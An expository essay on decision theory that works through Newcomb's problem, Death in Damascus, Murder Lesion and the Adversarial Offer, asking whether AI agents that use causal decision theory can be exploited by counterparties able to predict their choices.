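# Death in Damascus and the Adversarial Offer: can an AI agent be exploited by a counterparty that predicts its decisions?

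## Background: two ways to value a choice that has been predicted

Death in Damascus and the Adversarial Offer are problems in decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how its options will turn out. In both, someone predicts the agent's choice beforehand and acts on the prediction. In Death in Damascus, a man picks a city to hide in, knowing that Death has probably predicted which one. In the Adversarial Offer, a seller puts money into the boxes she expects a buyer not to take.

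An agent's choice when facing a predictor depends on its decision rule, the way it turns its beliefs and goals into a choice. The two leading rules recommend the same choice in nearly all ordinary situations, but can recommend different ones when the choice has been predicted. Philosophers have argued about which rule is right since 1969, mostly using an older problem in which the predictor gives money away.

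### Expected utility

Both rules build on expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it would be (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products for each option. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead. Failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has had fun. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

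There is a bad argument for choosing fun instead. If she will pass, fun is better than study (5 against 1), and if she will fail, fun is still better (−2 against −8), so fun is better whatever happens. Decision theorists say that one option *dominates* another when it is better in every possible state of the world, and dominance is normally a very good reason to choose something. Dominance is not a good reason here because whether she passes depends on her choice: studying makes passing more likely.

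Everyone accepts that diagnosis, but difficulties arise when an act is evidence about the state of the world without influencing it. Such problems are usually called *Newcomb-like*. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines them as cases where an action carries evidence about the world beyond its causal effect.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a reliable predictor forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

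| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates because it pays $1,000 more in either column. That settles the matter only if the columns are more like the weather than like the student's exam result.

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by the outcome to be expected given that the agent chooses it. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, sets the two formulas side by side. Let K range over the complete ways things might stand in matters outside the agent's control, and let V(A, K) be the value of doing A when K holds. Then:

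CDT value of A = Σ P(K) × V(A, K)

EDT value of A = Σ P(K | A) × V(A, K)

The two formulas differ only in the probability they use to weight each outcome. CDT uses the plain probability of the state, while EDT uses the probability of the state *given the act*.

Suppose now that the prediction accuracy, the probability that the prediction matches the agent's choice, is 99%. EDT gives

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
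- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and one-boxing wins by a mile. For CDT we need the probability that the million is in the box before the agent treats its own choice as a clue. Call it q. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. An agent that thinks itself equally likely to go either way has q = 0.5, and gets $500,000 against $501,000. If it is already sure that it will take both boxes, q falls to 0.01 and the values are $10,000 and $11,000. The number q shifts as the agent makes up its mind, but here that does no harm, because two-boxing stays exactly $1,000 ahead throughout. (In Death in Damascus the ranking itself flips.)

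The predictor doesn't need to be especially accurate, either. The philosopher David Lewis showed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that EDT favours one-boxing as soon as the probability of getting the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. If the predictor is equally good at identifying one-boxers and two-boxers, an accuracy just over 50.05% is enough.

### Why the richer agents have not won the argument

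One-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. If the aim is money, that is an obvious point in favour of one-boxing.

The causalist answers that the contents of the box are already fixed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice is better. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows what its best-informed adviser would recommend before she signals, so it seems perverse to do anything else.

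Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that he never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". On this view, the two-boxer takes all the money available to him, while the one-boxer is offered more but leaves some behind. Wells supports this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a parallel case. An observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the chooser has blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue grows vastly richer because the observer offers Blue more, even though Blue throws away $1,000 a month and Green could not have done any better.

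A one-boxer will object that eye colour is nothing like a choice. Blue already knows the colour of his eyes, so taking one box tells him nothing new about what it contains, and EDT itself would have him take both. In Newcomb's problem, the choice does give the agent new evidence about the contents. This is a fair objection to the parallel, but it does not successfully defend the argument from wealth, because it assumes that a good choice is one that is good news. Wells makes the same complaint about the version of the argument that uses average returns. The average return on an option is its EDT value, so that version gives someone who doubts EDT no reason to maximise it.

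Gallow presents the disagreement as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Fred saw a million dollars in his left box and took only that box, leaving behind the $1,000 he could see in the other. Erica saw that her left box was empty and took both. Fred ended up richer, but Erica still thinks he chose badly, so even she does not believe that the richer player always chose more wisely. She replies that she and Fred had different evidence and so faced different choices, whereas she and Chloe faced the same choice. Chloe thinks a comparison is fair only if both players had the same money available to them. Their disagreement about which players had the same opportunity is the same as the dispute over the two formulas.

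Lewis looked for a claim that both sides could accept. He wanted one-boxers to admit at least that a good enough predictor can arrange for rational people to end up poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people who make the choice that EDT condemns. No such predictor is possible, because once the policy has been convincingly announced, the condemned choice becomes excellent news and EDT approves of it. An evidentialist therefore never has to expect that the choice she thinks rational will be the badly paid one, so she has no reason to accept the claim. Lewis reported that he had failed to find neutral ground and called the result a standoff.

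The disagreement over Newcomb's problem has lasted. Nozick remarked in 1969 that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). In the survey of philosophers reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 39.0% of respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% towards one, and the rest gave some other answer. The 48 decision theorists in the same data were less divided, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% one, according to the blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, whose author thinks the specialists are "astonishingly wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* likewise describes CDT as the prevailing view among people who draw the distinction.

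Some theorists favour policy-level choice over valuing single acts in either way. The agent works out the best overall plan or decision procedure and then acts on it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) presents one such theory, functional decision theory, as a replacement for both CDT and EDT.

### Missing a prize and volunteering for a loss

Newcomb's problem has a feature that makes it a poor stick to beat CDT with. The two-boxer still goes home with at least $1,000 more than she brought. She has missed a prize, and nobody has taken anything from her. Nor could anyone easily do so by charging admission. As Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, observe, a causal decision theorist can foresee that the opaque box will be empty, and then won't pay more than $1,000 to play. (With a predictor who errs 1% of the time the ceiling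 rises to $11,000, which is also what two-boxers collect on average.)

Followers of any decision theory can miss out on a prize. For any decision rule, we can imagine an eccentric who pays people for using a different one. The rule does badly there, and it is hard to see why that should count against it. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that it is unrealistic to expect a decision theory to always earn the most money.

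They do think it reasonable to ask that an agent not lose money *voluntarily*, meaning that it loses money when it could have walked away and lost nothing. This is a much more modest demand, and the eccentric gives us no general way to make an agent violate it. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer's best excuse is that the million was never there for her to take. That excuse is weaker for an agent that pays to enter a losing trade, because it could have kept its money whatever the predictor had done.

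A loss of this kind may show up only on average. The expected loss on a trade is the average amount the agent would lose per trade over a long run of trades, given how often the prediction is right. If a ticket costs $10 and pays $30 one time in four, buyers get back $7.50 on average and have an expected loss of $2.50, although a quarter of them come out $20 ahead. The agent's own estimate when it chooses may be quite different, and for an agent that follows CDT, it can be different enough that a losing trade looks attractive.

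A defender of CDT might object that this calculation already assumes EDT, because the dispute is about how to calculate an expectation. A certain loss would therefore be stronger evidence against CDT than an expected one. A *Dutch book* is a set of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a coin lands heads, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and receives exactly $1, however the coin lands. We can see that something has gone wrong without a theory of expectation. Dutch books also matter to causal decision theorists for another reason. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and CDT is a version of expected utility maximisation.

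Someone else profits from a voluntary loss. If a trade exists that followers of CDT accept and lose on, anyone able to predict them has a reason to offer it repeatedly, so it is not much comfort that such situations rarely arise by themselves. Newcomb's problem creates no such incentive, since whoever stages it has to be an extraordinary forecaster and give away millions of dollars for nothing in return. It is therefore quite reasonable to dismiss that problem on the ground that nobody will ever face it. Even someone convinced that one-boxing is right could go on using CDT in daily life, because she can expect to miss almost nothing in prizes by doing so.

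### Programs as choosers

The danger may still seem remote for human buyers, because people are only somewhat predictable and a shopkeeper can't predict a stranger's next decision by examining her brain. An AI agent, however, is a program, and Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the limiting case, in which the buyer is a deterministic program whose source code the seller knows. The seller can then predict the buyer's behaviour perfectly by running the program, however clever its reasoning. Agents built on today's language models are some way from that limit, since developers often keep the model private and let it pick its words partly at random. But a counterparty (the other side of a trade or negotiation) may well have access to the same model, and can try the planned offer on it many times before making the offer to the agent.

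Copying also makes it possible to set up an old thought experiment in practice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two partners in crime must each confess or stay silent. In one standard version, both serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves eight. Confessing brings a shorter sentence whatever the partner does, so it dominates and CDT recommends it. Now suppose each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. Under EDT, the expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years for confessing and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years for silence, so EDT recommends silence. Philosophers had to imagine psychological twins to make that confidence plausible. Soares and Levinstein describe the twin as running the same decision algorithm, or a close approximation of it, which is literally true of two instances of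 one model.

Companies are beginning to let AI agents buy, sell and negotiate on their behalf. These agents then have money they can lose, and their counterparties have a motive to learn how they decide.

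## Death in Damascus: a choice that argues against itself

A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised, then recovers and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." That night the terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks at his door there. The man says he expected Death to look for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

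Versions of the tale go back at least to the ninth century. Gibbard and Harper brought it into decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), one of the papers that introduced CDT. In their version, Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in on the appointed day. The man knows how the book works, so he would take being in Aleppo tomorrow as strong evidence that it names Aleppo, and likewise for Damascus.

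If survival is worth 10 and death 0, his problem looks like this:

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Neither option dominates. As with Newcomb's boxes, nothing he does tonight can change what Death has already written.

### Why he cannot settle

Suppose the predictions are 99% accurate for both cities. Let p be the man's credence (degree of belief, as a probability) that he will go to Aleppo, and let q be his credence that the book names Aleppo. Then q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.01 + 0.98p. Under CDT, staying is worth 10q and going is worth 10(1 − q).

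Suppose he dislikes travel and starts out only 10% confident that he will go. Then q = 0.108, so staying is worth 1.08 and going is worth 8.92. Death is probably coming to Damascus, and he ought to leave. He knows that he acts on calculations like this one, so he becomes 90% confident that he will go. Now q = 0.892, so staying is worth 8.92 and going is worth 1.08. Death is probably coming to Aleppo, and he ought to stay. But if he decides to stay, leaving looks better again, by a wider margin than at first.

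This is *decision instability*, in which settling on an option gives the agent reason to prefer another. An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks best by CDT once the agent is sure of choosing it. When the man is sure he will stay, q is 0.01, so staying is worth 0.1 and going is worth 9.9. These values swap when he is sure he will go. Neither city is therefore ratifiable, whereas two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is.

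The man wants to switch whenever Death's predictions are more than 50% accurate, because at accuracy r the city he has settled on is worth 10(1 − r) and the other is worth 10r.

Amending CDT to require ratifiable choices doesn't help the man, who has none unless he can toss a coin whose result Death cannot foresee. Even where a ratifiable option exists, it may be a bad one. Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, recounts an example of Anil Gupta's that persuaded the philosopher Andy Egan to abandon the requirement. Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or abstain. Because of how various brain lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would do better with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers would do better with cigars. Both would do worst by abstaining, while people who abstain are best off abstaining. Only abstaining is ratifiable, but if Samantha finds herself leaning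 towards cigars or cigarettes, she has excellent reason to think that abstaining would be her worst option.

### Letting the deliberation run

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed following the man's wavering to see where it ends. In *deliberation dynamics*, the man treats each calculation as evidence about what he will do. He raises his credence in the option that currently looks better, revises his beliefs about the world to match, and calculates again. He stops when his options look equally good, because he then has no reason to favor either one.

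Suppose the man raises his credence that he will go to the better city by two percentage points for every unit of its lead. If he starts out 10% confident that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo leads by 7.84 units, so his credence rises to about 26%. Aleppo then leads by 4.77 units, which raises his credence to 35%. Further steps take it to 41%, 45% and on towards 50%, where both cities are worth 5 units.

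A man who shifts more sharply, by ten points per unit, jumps from 10% to 88%, back to 13% and up again to 85%. He also approaches 50%, but very slowly. Armendt (2019) explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that an agent who adjusts continuously will reach the tie in this problem, while one who moves in steps may swing back and forth unless the steps shrink.

The tie in the middle comes from the symmetry of the story. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, makes the journey cost 1:

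| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Staying is still worth 10q, but going is now worth 9(1 − q) − q, or 9 − 10q. The two are equal when q = 0.45, so the trip is worth the money only if he thinks Death is more than 55% likely to be in Damascus. His credence in going, p, then satisfies 0.01 + 0.98p = 0.45, so p ≈ 0.449. (Khan prints 0.474, which doesn't follow from these payoffs at 99% accuracy.) At that point, each option is worth 4.5.

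With a weaker predictor, the man's equilibrium confidence that he will go is even lower. At 60% accuracy it falls to 25%, and at 55% or below the instability disappears because staying becomes ratifiable.

EDT consistently recommends staying in the costly version. Staying has an expected utility of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and going has 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9. He will almost certainly die in either city, and staying saves him the fare.

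The equilibrium is awkward for CDT because the man has worked out how confident he should be about each act but still has no reason to do one instead of the other. Harper quotes Gibbard making a similar point about mixed strategies, in which a player leaves the choice to chance. A player who adopts the equilibrium mixture has no better option, but every alternative is just as good.

### Murder Lesion

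In 2007 Egan used decision instability to argue that CDT is false. In his Murder Lesion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She has practised and thinks she would hit him. However, a brain lesion causes people both to attempt murder and to have a shaking hand when they shoot, and most people who shoot have the lesion and miss. Mary doubts she will shoot, so she doubts she has the lesion, and CDT recommends shooting. Egan thinks shooting is plainly irrational, because it is irrational to choose an act that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

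The philosopher James M. Joyce built a version with exact numbers, which Harper reproduces. The target is now a despot whose death would benefit the country. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and holding fire 0. One person in five has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% shoot, and every shot misses. Of the others, 10% shoot, and every shot hits. Two-thirds of shooters therefore have the lesion, compared with about one in nineteen of those who hold fire.

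| What the agent believes about the choice | Credence in having the lesion | Value of shooting | Value of holding fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the population figures | 0.20 | 2 | 0 |
| Sure to shoot | 0.67 | −16.7 | 0 |
| Sure to hold fire | 0.05 | 7.9 | 0 |
| About 32% likely to shoot | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the recommendation Egan attacks, and the second shows why it seems irrational. The third row is a problem for his own verdict, because an agent who firmly decides not to shoot has good reason to think that a shot would hit. Only the last row is an equilibrium.

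Whether an agent reaches the equilibrium depends on how it revises its credences. In an appendix to Harper's chapter, Sona Ghosh ran Joyce's case on a computer. One updating rule reached the equilibrium after 164 rounds. She first added 30 to every payoff, because that rule cannot handle negative numbers. Another rule, which the game theorist John Nash had used, ended up alternating between a 7% and an 86% credence in shooting. A version of this second rule that took smaller and smaller steps did converge.

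### The case that nothing is wrong

Armendt replies that Egan has misread CDT. It recommends whatever looks best on the agent's current beliefs, not whatever looked best at the start. Once Mary is convinced that she will shoot, and therefore that she would miss, it recommends holding fire. Each recommendation was right for the beliefs she had at the time. Armendt suspects that Egan's intuition comes from following Mary's deliberation for only one step, although after another step shooting would look better again.

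Joyce argues for a stricter rule, that you should act on your calculations only if they include all the relevant evidence you can get for free. Someone who shoots based on the first row is like a blackjack player who takes another card without looking at the one she already holds. In an unstable problem, your own leanings keep giving you free evidence until the two acts are tied, so you should wait until then to choose. Either act is then permissible, and you pick one.

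Arntzenius reaches the equilibrium by another route. *No Regrets* (2008) starts from a maxim he names after Edith Piaf, which rules out choices that a rational chooser can already tell she will later regret. He tests it on another of Egan's cases, in which Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Johnny would like them dead (worth 10 to him) but doesn't want to die himself (−100), and not pressing is worth 0. He is 99% sure he is not a psychopath, which makes pressing worth 8.9. But he thinks that someone who pressed would be 90% likely to be one, so once he is sure he will press, its value falls to −89. In equilibrium, he is about 10% confident that he will press and about 9% confident that he is a psychopath. Arntzenius thinks a rational Johnny would end his deliberation with those credences.

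Arntzenius admits that this has an odd consequence, which is that decision theory now assesses Johnny's credences about what he will do and no longer tells him which act is rational. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many such cases the proposal also depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account. Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that CDT should leave the agent undecided about the button instead of telling him to press it. He adds that there may be several such undecided states, and would accept only the best of them by some measure.

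Armendt regards both equilibrium requirements as optional. Deliberation takes time, and a person who has to act before reaching the tie can rationally follow the beliefs she has. The exact equilibrium is also hard to find outside simple problems. His practical advice is to recognise where the deliberation is heading and just pick, which he thinks Joyce and Arntzenius could both accept.

These replies defeat Egan's argument as he stated it, since CDT never recommends the act that the agent currently expects to turn out worse. Ahmed (2010) also argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's examples add nothing to the case against CDT, and that anyone unmoved by Newcomb's problem should be unmoved by these too. But two-boxers can be content with their choice while they are making it, whereas the man in Damascus can't be content with either city.

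### A permission that disappears when used

That discomfort is the basis of a different objection, which Gallow states in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* without relying on any intuition about murder. If a theory permits an act, the permission shouldn't lapse as soon as someone uses it, but CDT's permissions can. According to CDT, going is rational while the man expects to stay, but if he takes that advice and realises what he is doing, going becomes irrational. Gallow thinks such a permission isn't genuine.

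The same fault can appear in problems that include a good option. You must choose one of three doors. Door X costs you $100 and door P pays you $100. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor foresaw you choosing X, and nothing otherwise. For some reason, you are currently confident that you will choose X. CDT then recommends Q, since there is probably $101 behind it. Yet you know that you will get nothing if you choose Q, and that P would have paid $100. Joyce would presumably tell you to deliberate for longer, and you would soon settle on P. Armendt's more permissive view has more trouble with this case, because it treats CDT's advice at each moment as correct for that moment.

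Joyce also has an answer for Death in Damascus. He says your act must look best on the information you have *when you pick*, and until you have picked, you don't know which city you will choose. This works well enough for a choice made in an instant. But the man travels all night, so he has time to notice that he is going to Aleppo. If he can still turn round, the same reasoning gives him a reason to do so, and then a reason to turn round again.

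Those who want to avoid this can look for a *stable* theory, one whose verdicts don't change with the agent's opinion about what it will do. EDT is stable, and so are some revised versions of CDT, but Gallow proves that any plausible stable theory must give up the *Sure Thing Principle*. According to this principle, if your choice can't affect whether some event happens, and two options are equally rational supposing it doesn't happen, then you can rank them by supposing it does.

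The proof starts with Death in Damascus. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and Death predicts perfectly, but with a small probability δ he ignores his prediction and waits in Damascus. If he does, Aleppo is better. Otherwise the problem is the same as the original, and a stable theory must rank the cities equally because every factor the theory uses is the same for both. The Sure Thing Principle then implies that Aleppo is better overall.

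But the principle also supports the conflicting conclusion that the cities tie. Death's lapses change the expected values only if the man chooses Aleppo, in which case Aleppo's value rises from 0 to δ and Damascus's falls from 1 to 1 − δ. Suppose instead that Death never lapses, but that if the man chooses Aleppo, there is a 2δ chance that both cities are worth one half. The expected values are the same as before. The principle requires us to ignore an event in which both cities have the same value, so in this version they must tie. Gallow assumes that, for someone neutral about risk, a stable theory treats problems with the same expected values alike. Aleppo would then have to be both better than Damascus and equal to it.

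Each side therefore has to give something up. Instability is still uncomfortable, but Gallow's proof shows why a causalist might accept it. Orthodox CDT keeps the Sure Thing Principle, which looks like common sense.

### An evidentialist who deliberates

Deliberation can also change what EDT recommends. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a predictor can anticipate an agent's act only through the beliefs and desires that produce it. If the agent knew those fully, her act would tell her nothing more about the prediction. Simon Huttegger modelled this as a process in which, as the agent deliberates, the probability of a given prediction given one act moves towards its probability given the other. Once the two are equal, EDT and CDT use the same probabilities and agree. In Newcomb's problem, the evidentialist ends up taking both boxes.

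Khan applied Huttegger's process to the version of Death in Damascus in which travelling reduces the payoff by 1. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the traveller stays, and b the probability that he is there if she leaves for Aleppo. EDT values staying at 10a and going at 9 − 10b, so it favours staying whenever a + b is more than 0.9. If a and b approach each other at equal speed, their sum stays the same, so EDT's recommendation does too. If Death predicts both choices with 99% accuracy, a + b = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, so the traveller stays. If he is only 80% accurate about people who go, the sum is 0.81 and she goes.

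In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the case for one-boxing depends on the gap between the two probabilities, so it disappears if the gap closes. Khan shows that in the Damascus problem, a deliberating evidentialist can reach the causalist's equilibrium only if she starts in exactly the right place or her two kinds of adjustment run at exactly the right relative speeds. Deliberation therefore doesn't make the two theories agree, and the evidentialist's plain answer is still to save the fare.

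### No trade and no way out

Death in Damascus shows something strange about causal reasoning, but it is a poor test of whether anyone can exploit an agent that reasons this way. Death doesn't trade with the traveller, set the payoffs to suit himself, or take payment when the traveller guesses wrong. A bookmaker could add a sale to the story by offering the traveller a ticket that pays out if he survives. The traveller also has no safe option. If Death's predictions are 99% accurate, the traveller is 99% likely to die in whichever city he chooses, whatever decision rule he uses, so his loss is not voluntary.

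Murder Lesion does have a safe option, since an agent who doesn't shoot loses nothing. On Joyce's numbers, people who shoot lose 16.7 on average, yet Joyce's defence of CDT permits shooting. But nobody collects those losses. To make money from a causal decision theorist, a counterparty would have to predict the choice, set the payoffs accordingly and keep the losses, while leaving the theorist free to walk away.

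## The Adversarial Offer: how a seller profits from causal reasoning

Oesterheld and Conitzer designed a sale that meets all of these conditions. A seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer cares only about money, is neutral about risk, and has no coin or similar device whose result the seller can't foresee. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case Adversarial Offer. The buyer's profit looks like this:

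| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The box he buys is empty if she predicted correctly and holds $3 if she didn't. She collects $1 on every sale and hands over $3 on one sale in four, so she makes an average of $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 per sale. If he walks away, he loses nothing and she takes her money back out of the boxes. Under EDT, either purchase has an expected value of −$0.25, so he should walk away.

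### Why CDT recommends buying

CDT uses the buyer's probabilities as they stand before he treats his own choice as evidence. Let p1 be his probability that the seller predicted B1, p2 that she predicted B2, and p0 that she predicted no purchase. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, so he gives it a probability of p0 + p2 of being full. For B2, the probability is p0 + p1. Since p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1, the two probabilities add up to

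(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 can't both be less than one half. So at least one box is, by his own reckoning, 50% likely or more to hold $3. It is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so CDT values buying it at $0.50 or more above buying nothing.

This holds whatever he believes about the prediction. Suppose he suspects that she expected him to buy B1, with p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.3 and p0 = 0.1. Then he thinks B1 is 40% likely to be full and B2 70%, so he expects a profit of $1.10 from buying B2. Once he has paid his dollar and knows which box he chose, he agrees with the seller that it is 75% likely to be empty and worth 75 cents.

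Experience doesn't stop him from buying, either. After a thousand such purchases he will have lost about $250 and will have excellent evidence that the seller is right three times in four. But his probabilities that each of today's boxes contains money must still add up to at least 1, so at least one box still looks like a bargain.

Joyce's advice was to keep deliberating until your own leanings give you no new information. In this sale, deliberation changes how good each box looks, but it never makes walking away look best. Suppose that when the seller is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the two options the buyer didn't choose. A buyer who is 80% sure he will walk away, and thinks he is equally likely to pick either box if he doesn't, believes each box is 81% likely to be full. Each then looks like a profit of $1.44, so he becomes less sure that he will walk away.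 Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, points out that in a closely related problem this process drives the credence in the safe option to zero. The same happens here, and the buyer ends up evenly divided between B1 and B2, each of which still looks 69 cents better than nothing. On Joyce's view he may now pick either. If the seller can still predict his pick 75% of the time, she makes her 25 cents on average.

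### How little skill the seller needs

The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + e and puts $F in each box that she expects the buyer to leave. Her average gain per sale is 1 − (1/2 − e)F, which is positive if F is less than 2/(1 − 2e). The buyer still thinks that some box is at least 50% likely to be full, so he expects a profit of at least F/2 − 1, which is positive if F is more than 2. For any F between 2 and 2/(1 − 2e), the seller therefore profits on average while the buyer expects to profit. As F falls toward 2, her average gain rises toward 2e.

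At an accuracy of 0.55, e is 0.05 and the upper limit is about $2.22. With a filling of $2.10, the seller gains $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055 per sale, while the buyer expects to gain at least $0.05. The seller could raise her gain to nearly $0.10 by reducing the filling towards $2.

The seller can also add boxes. With n boxes at $1 each, and at most one purchase as before, she fills at least n − 1 of them whatever she predicts. The buyer's probabilities for each box being full must therefore add up to at least n − 1, so he must give some box at least an (n − 1)/n chance of being full. He buys if F is more than n/(n − 1). A seller with accuracy r profits if F is less than 1/(1 − r). Some value of F satisfies both conditions whenever r is greater than 1/n.

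With ten boxes, for example, a seller who is right only 20% of the time can put $1.20 in each box that she expects the buyer not to choose. The buyer thinks that some box is at least 90% likely to be full, and expects a profit of at least 8 cents from buying it for $1. The seller pays out $1.20 on 80% of sales and keeps an average of 4 cents per sale.

With ten boxes, a seller who predicts correctly one time in five is twice as accurate as one who guesses. In every version, the seller needs some advantage over guessing, and her profit shrinks as that advantage shrinks. At 50.5% accuracy with two boxes, she makes less than a cent on the dollar, which may not cover the cost of predicting the buyer's choice.

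### Passing up money instead of losing it

The Adversarial Offer resembles an earlier case, the Frustrater, which Spencer and Wells use against CDT in *Why Take Both Boxes?* An agent may take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. The boxes together contain $100. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, put the $100 in B if he expected her to take A, in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope.

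Whatever the agent believes, the CDT values of boxes A and B add up to $100. At least one box therefore has a CDT value of $50 or more, so CDT never recommends the envelope, which contains $40. If the Frustrater is right about 90% of the people who take a box, those people collect at most $10 on average, when they could have taken the $40.

For an expected-utility theory, this is nearly the same problem as the sale. Subtracting $40 from every payoff turns the envelope into "buy nothing" and each box into a purchase at $40, and subtracting a constant never changes which option such a theory prefers. The difference matters to whoever sets up the problem, because the Frustrater gives money to everybody who plays, though less to a causal decision theorist, whereas the seller makes a profit. *Frustration and Delay* describes another case in which the agent gains less rather than losing money.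 One of two boxes holds $1 million, and the agent can choose a box now, or take a free $1,000 and choose in five minutes. *Frustration and Delay* argues that a causal decision theorist turns down the $1,000 and ends up foreseeably poorer by that amount, with no other benefit.

Two-boxers say they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem because they never had the chance to win a million. Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, accept that excuse but don't think it works against a frustrating predictor, because the agent faces the same amount of money whatever she tends to choose. The excuse also fails in the Adversarial Offer, where buyers have as good an opportunity as people who walk away. When the seller correctly predicts a purchase, the other box holds $3, so the buyer could have made $2 by choosing it instead. Someone who walks away, as predicted, could also have made at most $2.

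Spencer and Wells add an everyday parallel. A commuter can drive home on highway A or highway B, or take the ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry today and the other is much slower, but she doesn't know which is which. She thinks other commuters reason as she does, so whichever highway she chooses is probably the jammed one. This can happen without anyone predicting her choice, as long as the commuters think alike.

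### Could the seller really predict him?

The best defence of CDT would be to show that no seller can predict the buyer's choice well enough to profit. But any advantage over guessing is enough, so the buyer would have to be completely unpredictable, and people generally aren't. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, which has much the same structure. By October 2020, one online program that predicts its human opponents had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

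A causalist could reply that a predictable person isn't really following CDT, because following it properly includes outthinking the seller or acting too randomly for her to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this hard to accept, because it implies that no deterministic program could follow CDT against a seller who had its source code, however faithfully it did the calculations.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives a more careful version of the defence. It concerns Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, in which a person takes one box or two and then has to bet on whether the predictor foresaw the choice. If she compares whole plans by CDT, each plan looks worse as soon as she leans towards it. Neal imagines her with a button that switches her choice and a clock that will run out at a moment she can't foresee. She keeps switching, so her final choice depends on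 the exact timing of her last press, which can vary with how she fidgets or when her mind wanders. Following CDT has made her randomise, though she never decided to. Neal concludes that a rule against randomising is in effect a rule against using CDT, and that a predictor could succeed only by simulating her thoughts in detail. Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer.

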